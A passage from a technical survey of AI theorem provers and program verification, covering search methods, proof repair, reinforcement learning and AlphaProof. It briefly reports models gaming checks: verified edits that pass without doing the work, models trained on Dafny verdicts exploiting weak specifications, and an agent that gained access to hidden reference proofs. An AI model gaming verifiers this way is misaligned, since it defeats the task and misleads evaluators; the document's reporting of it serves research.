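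In practice, the abilities of the verifier and the proof writer matter more than these theoretical limits. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 classical algorithms with identical specifications in three languages. Gemini-3 Flash succeeded on 40.3 per cent of them in Dafny, where the solver finds much of the proof automatically. Its success rate fell to 24.7 per cent in Verus, which adds constraints on memory, and to 7.8 per cent in Lean, which requires explicit proofs. The models wrote new code for each language, so some of the extra failures must be faulty programs rather than false rejects. But the tasks were the same, so the differences reflect the language and the verifier. Many rejections were also temporary, as letting Gemini-3 revise its attempts roughly tripled its success rate in Dafny.

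Proof2Fix treats a failed proof as a sign of a bug. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier sometimes can't prove correct code, but they think programmers can mostly work around this. Ten of their 80 failed proofs occurred because a loop invariant or a called routine's postcondition was too weak. Dafny similarly rejects a correct Find method without its invariants. Proof2Fix found edits that passed verification for three of the ten, but none of them was a proper fix.

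### How many correct programs go unproved?

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a language model can prove that its own programs are correct. They used two sets of tasks in Lean. Verina has 189, each a single function, and VeriBench has 153, including introductory exercises, functions from Python's standard library and a few security tasks. Each task comes with a precondition, a postcondition and tests. For each task the model, either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.1, wrote one program, which then went through up to four stages:

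1. Lean compiled the program. The model could retry up to three times.
2. Lean ran the tests.
3. The model had up to 50 attempts to prove that the program met its specification, and saw Lean's errors after each failure.
4. If all of these failed, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove the opposite, by finding a permitted input on which the program violated the postcondition.

Each run of Lean had a limit of 120 seconds. A program that passed the tests but received neither kind of proof remained undecided; the researchers call such programs "prover-limited". The results were as follows:

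| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |

Across both models and both benchmarks, 382 programs passed the tests. The models proved 66 of them correct (17 per cent), proved none wrong, and left 316 undecided. VeriBench's tests rejected many more programs than Verina's, which suggests that VeriBench's tasks are harder, and each model proved only one program correct there.

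The zero could mean that the programs that passed the tests were correct, or that some were wrong and the models failed to prove it. Refuting a program is difficult because the model has to guess an input on which the program fails and then prove that it does, and nothing in the experiment searched for such inputs automatically. Amrollahi and colleagues still favour the first explanation, conceding that most of the undecided programs are probably correct and reporting that every one they inspected was.

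The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the models overfitted these tests. The tasks are small, and *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that its tests execute every line of the reference programs. The experiment does show how many correct programs a search may lose if it requires a proof. If nearly all of the undecided programs are correct, the proof stage failed to accept about four out of five correct programs that reached it. Amrollahi and colleagues argue that the result still matters because the user of an undecided program has no verified reason to trust it.

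The share of undecided programs depends heavily on the prover. Ye and colleagues report that the best model in their original tests, OpenAI's o3, proved only 4.9 per cent of Verina's 189 tasks with one attempt each. In December 2025, Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reported that its prover, Aristotle, had settled 183 of them, with 160 proofs and 23 disproofs. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* claims 100 per cent for Aleph. These are the companies' own figures, and Harmonic's are for programs supplied with the benchmark, not new ones written by a model. Even so, they suggest that a specialised prover would have left far fewer programs undecided than general-purpose models with 50 attempts.

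Harmonic's 23 disproofs also make the zero harder to interpret. *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA* (Shanker, 2025) says that the prover refuted these statements by finding counterexamples, so in each case the benchmark's own program did not meet the benchmark's own specification. The benchmark's maintainers may have corrected these errors before Amrollahi and colleagues used it. If not, some of the undecided programs may also have violated faulty specifications without the models detecting it.

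### Theorems and programs

A proof search can stop at the first proof the checker accepts. A long, clumsy proof may be harder to read or slower to check than an elegant one, but it establishes the same theorem.

A search for a program cannot always accept any result that passes the verifier, because people also run the program. One of Aristotle's proofs on Verina shows that an implementation of selection sort sorts correctly. Merge sort meets the same specification, but it sorts a million numbers with about 20 million comparisons, while selection sort needs about 500 billion. If the specification doesn't limit the running time, verification gives no basis for choosing between them.

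A verified program can therefore fail a held-out test that checks something the specification omits. Stroebl and colleagues found a program that passed HumanEval's original tests but exceeded the time limit in the larger suite, because it contained a loop that was too slow for large inputs. A proof that the program returned the right values would not have ruled it out.

Programs that meet the same specification can also return different results. Amrollahi and colleagues wrote a specification that requires a filter to accept only certain rearrangements of a list, and they point out that a filter that rejects everything satisfies it. Similarly, some of Proof2Fix's verified edits make a routine call itself to obtain its own postcondition, so the routine passes verification without doing its work.

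For each failure that it could fix, Proof2Fix generated 124 candidate fixes on average, and about five of them verified. The verifier accepts all of these, so choosing among them requires another criterion. Huang and colleagues left that choice to the programmer and planned to add a way to rank the fixes.

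## How does a learned prover use the checker while it searches?

Most candidates in a proof search fail, and a bare rejection gives little guidance on what to try next. Provers differ mainly in how often they consult the checker and what they do with its output. Some submit one tactic at a time, while others submit a whole proof. Many also feed error messages back to the model or split the theorem into lemmas.

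### One tactic at a time

In step-by-step search, the model reads the current goal and proposes several tactics. The proof assistant runs each one and returns either the remaining goals or an error. The search drops the tactics that fail, and the model proposes more tactics for the new goals. This produces a tree with the theorem at its root. The tree grows quickly, so the search needs a rule for choosing which goal to expand next.

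Most such provers follow GPT-f, according to *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024). Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, built GPT-f for Metamath, a proof system whose only rule is substitution. A language model assigns a probability to everything it writes, including each tactic. GPT-f scores a goal by adding the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tactics that led to it, which ranks goals by the product of those probabilities. The search then runs as follows:

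1. Put the theorem in a queue of open goals.
2. Take the goal with the highest score and sample 32 tactics for it.
3. Remove duplicates, run the rest, and add the goals that each valid tactic leaves to the queue.
4. Repeat until the theorem is proved or the search has expanded 128 goals.

This is best-first search. Suppose that the model proposes three tactics for a theorem g. Tactic A has probability 0.6 and leaves one goal, a. Tactic B has probability 0.3 and leaves two goals, b and c. Tactic C has probability 0.1 and fails. With natural logarithms, the search might continue like this:

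| Step | Goal expanded | Result | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g | A leaves a; B leaves b and c; C fails | a (−0.51), b (−1.20), c (−1.20) |
| 2 | a | a tactic with probability 0.4 leaves a₁ | b (−1.20), c (−1.20), a₁ (−1.43) |
| 3 | b | a tactic proves b | c (−1.20), a₁ (−1.43) |
| 4 | c | a tactic with probability 0.5 leaves c₁ and c₂ | a₁ (−1.43), c₁ (−1.90), c₂ (−1.90) |

Every further tactic lowers the score, so the search leaves A's branch after one step and tries B. Polu and Sutskever note this tendency to explore widely before going deep. After step 4 the search returns to a₁, even though half of the work left by B is done. The score depends only on how likely the model was to write the tactics, so proving b does not change it.

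Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, designed a search around the fact that a tactic is useful only if the prover can prove all the goals it leaves. They trained the model to act also as a critic, which estimates the probability that the prover can prove a given goal. Each pass of the search has three stages:

1. Starting from the theorem, it chooses one tactic for each goal and follows that tactic to all its subgoals, until it reaches goals that it has not yet expanded.
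2. The model proposes tactics for all of those goals, and the proof assistant runs them.
3. The search assigns each of those goals a value: 1 if a tactic proved it, 0 if every tactic failed, and otherwise the critic's estimate. A parent's value is the product of its subgoals' values.

The search averages a tactic's values over all the passes that used it. It chooses a tactic based on this average, the model's probability for the tactic, and the number of times the search has already tried it.

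In the example, suppose that the first pass after expanding g follows A, and the critic rates a at 0.2. The second pass follows B and expands b and c together. A tactic proves b, and the critic rates c at 0.6, so B scores 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The third pass follows B again. Only c is open, so the pass continues to c₁ and c₂, which the critic rates at 0.5 and 0.4. This pass scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which lowers B's average to 0.4. That is still twice A's value, so the search will tend to stay with B, whereas GPT-f would go back to a₁.

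Multiplying the subgoals' values assumes that the subgoals are independent. Two Lean goals can depend on each other if a tactic has left an unknown term in both, because filling it in for one goal also sets it for the other. Lample and colleagues therefore separate only goals that share no unknowns.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar tree search with a small, 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its value function estimates how many steps a proof still needs, and the search rates a group of subgoals by its hardest unproved member. The choice of search rule had surprisingly little effect on how many problems the system solved. On the test half of miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems, it solved 195 of 244 with the value function and 193 without it. Raising the limit on each search from 512 passes to 8,192 added only seven problems. The value function made more difference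 in Lample and colleagues' system, which proved 68.6 per cent of a set of Metamath theorems with it and 64.8 per cent without it.

The kernel can still reject a proof after the search has closed every goal, because tactics sometimes build faulty proof terms. Lample and colleagues therefore ran the kernel's type check after every tactic. Wang and colleagues replayed the finished proof from the beginning and submitted it to Lean's ordinary checks.

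### Whole proofs and repeated sampling

Calling the checker after every tactic complicates the software, because the language model runs on specialised chips and the proof assistant on ordinary processors. *Baldur* (First et al., 2023) showed that a large model can prove theorems without these repeated calls. The model was Minerva, a language model trained on mathematical text, fine-tuned to write a complete Isabelle proof from the theorem's statement. Isabelle checked the proofs afterwards. Sampling 64 proofs took about 35 seconds per theorem, compared with 216 seconds for an earlier step-by-step search on the same hardware.

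With 64 samples, the model with 8 billion parameters proved 40.7 per cent of 6,336 theorems, slightly more than the 39.0 per cent reported for that earlier search. When it could also read the preceding lines of the file, it proved 47.5 per cent, partly because it copied and adapted nearby proofs. Thor, which combines a language model with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that tries to derive a goal from known facts, proved 57.0 per cent. Baldur proved some theorems that Thor missed, amounting to 8.7 per cent of the whole set, so the two together proved 65.7 per cent.

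Whole-proof generation relies on repeated sampling. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.02, a single attempt nearly always fails, but the chance of at least one success is about 0.5 after 35 attempts and about 0.87 after 100.

This calculation is too optimistic if 0.02 is an average over many theorems. Suppose the model has a success rate of 0.2 on one theorem in ten and no chance on the others. The average is still 0.02, but 100 attempts per theorem will prove about 10 per cent of the theorems, not 87 per cent. Repeated failures on a theorem are evidence that the model's chance there is small, so further attempts are less likely to succeed than the average rate of 0.02. Models also repeat themselves, as Baldur did when it often produced several copies of the same proof, and rechecking a failed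 proof cannot help.

In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) ran Kimina-Prover, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 660 problems from PutnamBench, which draws on the Putnam mathematics competition for undergraduates. It solved 10 problems with 64 attempts at each, and still 10 with 256. With a 2 per cent chance per attempt on each of the other 650, it would have solved about 98 per cent of them in the additional 192 attempts. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 32 billion parameters, went from 32 problems to 41 with the same increase in attempts.

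### Repairing a failed proof

Resampling discards the error message. Emily First, Markus Rabe and colleagues trained a second model to use it. This repair model received the statement, the failed proof and Isabelle's error message, for example that Isabelle could not determine which induction rule to use in the first line. For the same total number of samples, repair raised the share of theorems proved from 34.8 to 36.3 per cent. A repair model that saw the failed proof but not the error message did no better than resampling, so the gain came from the message.

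Li, Tian and Wang observe that Lean's error messages fall into a few types. For Kimina-Prover on miniF2F, three types made up 52 per cent of errors: `linarith` (a tactic for linear inequalities) finding no contradiction, unknown names, and unsolved goals. Very different proofs can therefore fail with the same message, and they argue that a model can learn repairs that carry over from one theorem to another.

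One search method keeps a tree of failed proofs. At each step it picks either the theorem, for which the model writes a fresh proof, or a failed proof, which the model tries to repair. The prompt includes only the chosen proof and its errors, so it does not grow as the search continues. If the search picks at random, only about six of 256 attempts are fresh proofs.

Let d be the chance that a fresh proof succeeds and r the chance that a repair does. Li, Tian and Wang show that, if both stay constant, a search that mixes fresh attempts with repairs beats resampling exactly when r is greater than d. With d = 0.001 and r = 0.005, the chance that at least one of 256 fresh attempts succeeds is 0.23, compared with 0.72 for the mixed search. If d is 0.02 instead, resampling succeeds with probability 0.99 and the mixed search with probability 0.75. Repair is most useful on problems that the model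 almost never solves directly.

The results fit this account. The original Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 41 PutnamBench problems, and a version with extra training only on complete proofs solved 44. After training on repairs, the model solved 104 when the search picked at random and 110 when it used a learned value function to pick. On miniF2F, where direct attempts already solved most problems, the score rose only from 84.4 to 86.9 per cent. Single repairs still rarely worked. On the hardest miniF2F problems, the most easily repaired of the ten most common errors disappeared in 4 per cent of cases, while a `linarith` failure disappeared in 0.07 per cent.

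Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, found no such advantage when they prompted models for repairs without training them further. They took difficult miniF2F problems on which each model had already failed, and gave it four new attempts per problem under several prompts:

| Prompt | Qwen3.6-27B, 167 problems | DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, 137 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Write a correct proof | 45 solved | 34 solved |
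| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the failed proof and its error | 40 | 12 |

Seeing a failed proof made both models worse. Qwen copied it outright in 16.6 per cent of samples and DeepSeek-Prover in 60.8 per cent, so these attempts were even less independent than fresh ones. Adding the error message recovered most of Qwen's loss, but mainly where the failed proof used obsolete Lean 3 syntax, a mechanical fault that can be identified from the message. In a longer test on 11 problems per model, with 64 attempts in sequence, repair also did no better than fresh attempts. The difference for Qwen was within the margin of error, but DeepSeek-Prover scored 24.5 per cent with repair and 75.3 per cent with fresh attempts.

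Training probably explains much of the disagreement between the two papers. A model trained to correct proofs can have r above d, while one without this training tends to repeat the failed proof.

*VERITAS* (Acharya, Liao et al., 2026) also uses models without further training, but it keeps the part of a failed proof that Lean accepted. In one miniF2F problem, the model had to prove that a number greater than 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. If a number n below 64 were equal to both x² and t³, then x would be below 8 and t below 4, which leaves few enough cases to check one by one. All five of Claude Haiku 5.5's initial proofs failed because the tactic it chose could not prove that t is below 4. VERITAS kept the steps up to "x is below 8" and gave the model the goal that Lean reported at that point, along with the rejected attempts and their errors. The model then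 proved the bound on t another way and completed the proof.

VERITAS first samples five proofs per problem, then searches for proofs of the problems that remain unsolved. On the miniF2F test problems, sampling solved 71.7 per cent with Haiku 5.5 and 61.1 per cent with GPT-6 Luna, and the search raised these figures to 86.9 and 82.8 per cent. Some rejected proofs were nearly complete. VERITAS found 10 of the 37 additional proofs with Haiku, and 17 of the 53 with Luna, by replacing a failed step with standard tactics or adding them at the end, without calling the model again. When the model could not see the rejected attempts and their errors, VERITAS proved four fewer theorems with Haiku and five fewer with Luna. Taking more than five samples might also have found some of the additional proofs.

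### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A partial proof of this kind helps only those later attempts that begin with the same steps. A lemma has its own statement and proof, so any later attempt can use it. A prover that works with lemmas typically proceeds like this:

1. The model states several lemmas and writes a proof of the theorem that relies on them, leaving a placeholder for each lemma's own proof.
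2. The checker determines whether the theorem follows from the lemmas.
3. The search tries to prove each lemma by sampling, by repair, or by splitting it again.
4. If a lemma resists, the model revises the plan but can keep every lemma already proved.
5. The checker examines the complete proof, which must contain no placeholders.

For the theorem about squares and cubes, the two bounds could be separate lemmas. The checker could then accept the bound on x and the final case check immediately, and only the bound on t would need further work.

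Keeping the lemmas that the checker accepts saves more attempts as proofs get longer. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports an average of about 18 lemmas per proof on PutnamBench. Suppose a model proves each of 18 lemmas with probability 0.5 per attempt. If it must prove all of them in the same attempt, it succeeds about once in 262,000 attempts. If it can keep each accepted lemma, it needs an average of 36 attempts at individual lemmas.

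The calculation assumes that the lemmas are true and that they imply the theorem. The checker can confirm the implication early, but the prover may make any number of attempts at a false lemma, since a rejected proof does not show that the statement is false. Even a good plan is of little use if the search cannot fill in the steps. Acharya and colleagues tested a method in which the model wrote sketches, a fixed set of tactics tried to fill the gaps, and the model received no output from Lean. Beyond the theorems proved by the initial samples, the method proved only two more with Haiku and four more with Luna.

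### What the feedback tells the search, and what it costs

| Feedback | What the search learns | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on a whole proof | whether it can stop | one compilation per attempt |
| Goals after a tactic | what remains to be proved | one call to the proof assistant per tactic |
| Error message and its position | which step failed, and sometimes why | no extra checking, but a longer prompt |
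| Verdict on a lemma | whether later attempts can rely on it | one compilation per attempt at the lemma |

An error message is most useful when it describes a local fault. *OProver* (2026) includes a sample of Lean's output in which one message reports a natural number where the proof needs a real number. Another reports that `linarith` found no contradiction between x ≤ y and y ≤ 0. These two facts are consistent, since x = y = 0 satisfies both. The mistake must therefore lie in an earlier step or in the theorem's statement, but the message points to the line with `linarith`. Lean would print the same kind of message if the facts did conflict but `linarith` was too weak to show it. That ambiguity may be one reason Li, Tian and Wang's model so rarely repaired this error.

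Checking a whole proof usually takes little time compared with writing it. Li, Tian and Wang found that compilation took negligible time compared with generating text. Much of the time in a short check is spent loading Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, so Acharya and colleagues put all the candidates from one round into a single file. Their search needed only four or five such checks per theorem. Even very large proofs can be checked. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean in November 2026, and that the organisation that develops Lean said the next day that its checker had accepted it.

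Step-by-step search calls the checker far more often than checking whole proofs does, though each call is short. Wang and colleagues limit a tactic to ten seconds, and the median tactic in their final system took 43 milliseconds. Running 32 searches on each of the 244 miniF2F problems took about three hours on 32 GPUs and 800 CPU cores. The time limit can be much longer for whole proofs. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) allows 600 seconds per check.

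Repair also makes the prompt longer, which takes more compute to process. In Li and Li's sequential tests, a prompt with earlier proofs and errors averaged about 9,100 tokens for Qwen, compared with 115 for a fresh attempt. In *Compile to Compress*, where the prompt holds only one failed proof, the average input for PutnamBench grew from 336 to 3,560 tokens, but the average output shrank from 10,146 to 3,555. Generating output takes most of the computing time, so the repairs took less compute than fresh proofs.

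### Results on miniF2F and PutnamBench

The best results on PutnamBench come from large systems. *Beyond the Library* (2026) lists Seed-Prover 1.5 as solving 581 of 672 problems, with a budget per problem of ten days on an H20 graphics processor, which costs roughly $168. In December 2025, when the previous best on the leaderboard was 462 of 660, Logical Intelligence reported that Aleph had solved 637. In August 2026 it reported that Aleph had solved all 672, at an average of $74 and about six hours per problem.

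By October, *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reported the same perfect score for an agent based on Claude Opus 5. The agent cost an average of $4.72 per problem, and the median problem needed seven compilations. For problems that ask for a value as well as a proof, the statement given to the agent included the value.

| System | Date | miniF2F test | PutnamBench | Budget per problem |
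|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | 2022 | 41.0% | – | 64 searches |
| REAP | November 2026 | 79.9% | 21 of 660 | 32 searches of up to 8,192 passes |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 with learned repair | 2026 | 86.9% | 110 of 660 | 64 proofs on miniF2F, 256 on PutnamBench |
| VERITAS with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2026 | 86.9% | – | 5 proofs, then up to 10 rounds of 6 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 2025 | – | 581 of 672 | 10 GPU-days |
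| Aleph | August 2026 | – | 672 of 672 | $74 on average |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT with Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | – | 672 of 672 | $4.72 on average |

The table is not a ranking of the search methods, because the models differ greatly in size and an "attempt" can mean one proof or a search of thousands of steps. Acharya and colleagues note that several miniF2F statements are false as formalised, which may explain part of the remaining gap on that benchmark.

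The hardest problems also take much more money and time than averages indicate. In the leaderboard that Li, Tian and Wang reproduce, Aleph solved 500 PutnamBench problems with a budget of $100 per problem, 637 with $400 and 668 with $1,400. *LEVER* (2026) describes another run, by the company NearAI, that solved all 672. The 520 cheapest problems took a median of 0.3 hours, while one of the hardest took five and a half days.

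A perfect score shows that the proofs are valid, but not that the system found them unaided, because the kernel also accepts valid proofs that were copied. Putnam problems are public, and a model may have seen solutions during training. The FORALL-LEAN-AGENT paper describes an audit that compared accepted proofs with reference proofs meant to be hidden from the agent. Some accepted proofs were nearly identical to the references, and the audit confirmed that the agent had gained access to the references.

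Private problems reduce this risk. ProofBench has 100 of them, at advanced undergraduate or graduate level. According to Epoch AI, a model may search Mathlib and run code over up to 40 turns before Lean's checker accepts or rejects its proof. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) showed four models at 100 per cent on 29 October 2026. It names three of them, and the cheapest, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took just under six minutes and cost $0.56 per problem.

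## How do provers learn from the checker's verdict?

Every proof that a search finds can serve as a training example without human labeling, because the checker has already accepted it. Human proofs are scarce by comparison. Google DeepMind extracted only about 300,000 pairs of a goal and the tactic a person applied to it from all of Mathlib for its prover AlphaProof. A prover that trains on its own accepted proofs can keep producing examples as long as it has suitable statements to attempt.

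### Expert iteration

The simplest way to do this is expert iteration, which alternates between search and training. Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, applied it to a version of GPT-f for Lean:

1. The current model searches for proofs of a fixed set of statements.
2. The system adds the steps of every accepted proof to a growing collection and removes duplicates.
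3. Training starts again from the original base model and makes one pass over the human proofs and the whole collection.
4. The new model replaces the old one, and the cycle repeats.

The collection also includes goals that a successful search visited but left unproved. These goals help train the value function that guides the search.

The number of Mathlib theorems proved, out of about 25,000, rose from 17,390 in the first round to 19,476 in the ninth. For theorems outside the training set, the success rate of a single search rose from 56.3 to 62.6 per cent. By the ninth round, the model had produced over 90 per cent of its own training data. Using the same compute for more searches with the first model produced a much smaller improvement.

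In a second experiment, retraining helped because the model learned enough from proofs of easier inequalities to prove harder ones. Polu and colleagues generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to different depths, and supplied human proofs only for a separate set of 100 easy examples. Expert iteration eventually proved six inequalities of the greatest depth, while repeated search without retraining proved none.

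Learning from the checker's verdict works only if the problem set contains problems just beyond what the model can already do. In one study, researchers wrote 327 competition-style statements by hand, and the model proved only 100. They took this as a sign that the steps in difficulty were too large.

### Eight attempts and one reward

Expert iteration trains a prover to imitate accepted proofs and makes little use of failed ones, while reinforcement learning can use both. In the simplest version, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 otherwise, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely and the others less likely.

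A widely used method is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for ordinary mathematics questions. The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt receives an advantage, which measures how it did relative to the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of each token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, within limits on how much one update can change these probabilities.

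Suppose the checker accepts one of eight attempts. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. The accepted proof has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, about 2.65, and each failure has an advantage of −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. The standard deviation here uses the group size, eight, as the divisor, as in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025). Using seven instead gives advantages of about 2.47 and −0.35.

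If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group teaches the model nothing. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The same happens if all eight succeed. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

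| Chance of success per attempt | Groups of eight with a usable signal |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% |
| 0.1 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 57% |
| 0.99 | 7.7% |

If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, more than nine in ten groups of eight attempts give no usable signal. With groups of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used, 47 per cent would give a usable signal on that problem, but each group would take eight times as much compute.

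The right set of problems also changes during training. As the model improves, problems that once gave mixed results become easy and stop contributing, while those with no successes contribute nothing until the model occasionally solves them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single success in eight attempts has an advantage of 2.65, whereas four successes in eight have an advantage of 1 each. If all eight rewards are identical, however, no weighting can extract information from them, so a person or program has to keep choosing problems that the model sometimes solves.

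It is less clear whether this training teaches new abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO beat a method that trained only on correct answers. GRPO improved the accuracy of a majority vote over several answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was correct. This suggests that training mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find. The deepest inequalities in the experiment by Polu and colleagues suggest that training can teach new abilities, although a much longer search might have solved some of them without retraining.

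### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof in July 2024. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes the full method. To obtain enough problems, the team started with about a million written in ordinary language. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned for autoformalisation translated these into about 80 million Lean statements, with many translations of each problem.

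Experts formalised about 2,500 problems by hand to start the translator's training. To get more examples, the researchers had the translator formalise problems that already had a trusted Lean version, then used a small version of AlphaProof to try to prove the two statements equivalent. The translations it proved equivalent brought the collection to about 70,000 examples. Lean experts later judged one translation of each of 50 olympiad problems and found 60 per cent correct.

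The prover is a network with 3 billion parameters that proposes tactics and estimates how many more steps a proof needs. It first learned from code and mathematical text, then from the human proofs in Mathlib. A tree search similar to HyperTree Proof Search uses these proposals and estimates. The search samples extra tactics at goals it visits often, and when a tactic leaves several subgoals, it prioritizes the one that looks hardest. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. If a proof splits into branches, only the longest branch counts toward the total.

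During the main training, a scheduler called the matchmaker chose the statements and randomly assigned each search to prove or disprove its statement. It prioritized new statements and those with a mix of successes and failures over those the prover had mastered or never solved. It also increased the search budget after failures and retired any statement the prover had disproved. These rules kept training in the middle rows of the table above.

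AlphaProof's network learned only from successful proofs and disproofs, plus human examples from Mathlib, which made up a tenth of the training data. Failed attempts affected the schedule but not the network. In this respect AlphaProof resembles a continuous form of expert iteration more than GRPO. The final prover solved about 30 per cent of past olympiad problems with 300 search steps each. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with far more search, so training did more than save search time.

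When the prover still couldn't solve a problem, the researchers trained it further on that problem. Gemini wrote variants of the problem in Lean, including simplifications, generalisations, possible lemmas and analogous problems. The most promising variants were used to generate more, for up to 15 rounds, which produced hundreds of thousands of statements. A copy of the prover then went through the same training loop on the target problem and its variants. Because the prover can solve some of the easier variants, it has successes to learn from even when it has none on the target problem.

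| Compute per problem | miniF2F test (corrected) | Past olympiad problems | Held-out PutnamBench problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

A TPU is a Google chip for running neural networks. The olympiad set has 258 problems and excludes geometry. With the largest compute budget, AlphaProof solved about three quarters of the problems in number theory and algebra but only a fifth of those in combinatorics.

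An earlier version of AlphaProof attempted the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad as soon as the problems were public. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each, and AlphaProof tried to refute them in ten-minute searches. It eliminated 99 per cent of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98 per cent of those to Problem 2, but only 7 per cent of those to Problem 6.

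AlphaProof proved both algebra problems and the number theory problem after training on variants of each for two to three days. One of the three was Problem 6, which only five human contestants solved. AlphaProof failed on the two combinatorics problems. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Their combined score of 28 out of 42 was in the silver-medal range, one point short of gold.

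The contestants had far less time than the prover and no experts to formalise the problems. The main training loop took about 80,000 TPU-days, and producing the Lean statements took about 100,000 more.

### Why a wrong translation can still be useful

If only about 60 per cent of the olympiad translations were correct, many of the 80 million training statements probably did not match the original problems, but Hubert and colleagues kept them. The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement, so a mistranslation does not make its verdict wrong.

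A translator formalizing the claim that (a − b) + b = a for all integers might declare a and b as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, and (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 instead of 3. The translated statement is therefore false, and the prover can disprove it with a = 3 and b = 5. This doesn't solve the original problem, but the prover still learns a fact about natural numbers in Lean and gets practice finding a counterexample.

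The instruction to prove or disprove matters because a system that attempted only proofs would waste its whole budget on every false translation. Translations with contradictory assumptions are still unhelpful, since anything follows from them and the prover learns only to spot the contradiction. Accuracy is also essential when people care about the particular problem, which is why experts translated the olympiad problems by hand.

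Weak statements do more harm when the model is learning to write programs than when it is learning to prove theorems. A model that proves the wrong theorem still gets practice in proving, but one that exploits a weak specification learns to avoid the task. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models with GRPO and related methods on Dafny's verdicts. The reward for verified programs rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of implementing the intended solutions. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks, training with several attempts per task raised the share of verified programs from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent.

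### Provers after AlphaProof

Later provers differ in what they learn besides complete proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (April 2025) is trained with reinforcement learning to break a theorem into subgoals that it can prove separately. Hubert and colleagues report that it proved 88.9 per cent of miniF2F problems but only 5.3 per cent of the held-out PutnamBench problems, compared with 27.9 per cent for AlphaProof on its smallest compute budget. The miniF2F figures are harder to compare because AlphaProof was tested on a corrected version of the benchmark.

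Goedel-Prover-V2, also from 2025, learns to use Lean's error messages to correct its proofs. To train a prover to repair its proofs, Li and colleagues collected pairs of failed and accepted proofs of the same problem from the prover and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet explain how to get from the failed proof to the accepted one. After training on these examples, the prover repeatedly revised its own failed proofs, and the successful revisions became new training data. Repetition matters because a prover that has learned to fix its usual mistakes starts to make different ones.

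The comparison suggests that training on error messages helped more than training on additional proofs. The version trained on 22,400 examples, a balanced mixture of repairs and direct proofs, solved more than twice as many PutnamBench problems as the version trained on 43,000 direct proofs alone. Claude's explanations may account for part of the difference.

ByteDance's Seed-Prover is trained with reinforcement learning and writes out long reasoning before each proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reported in July that the system had proved 121 of 155 past olympiad problems, and 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems with its lightest search budget. At that year's olympiad, it solved one problem with a medium budget and three with a heavy one, while a companion system solved the geometry problem. Its successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, appeared in December and solved nearly three times as many PutnamBench problems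 with a much larger budget.

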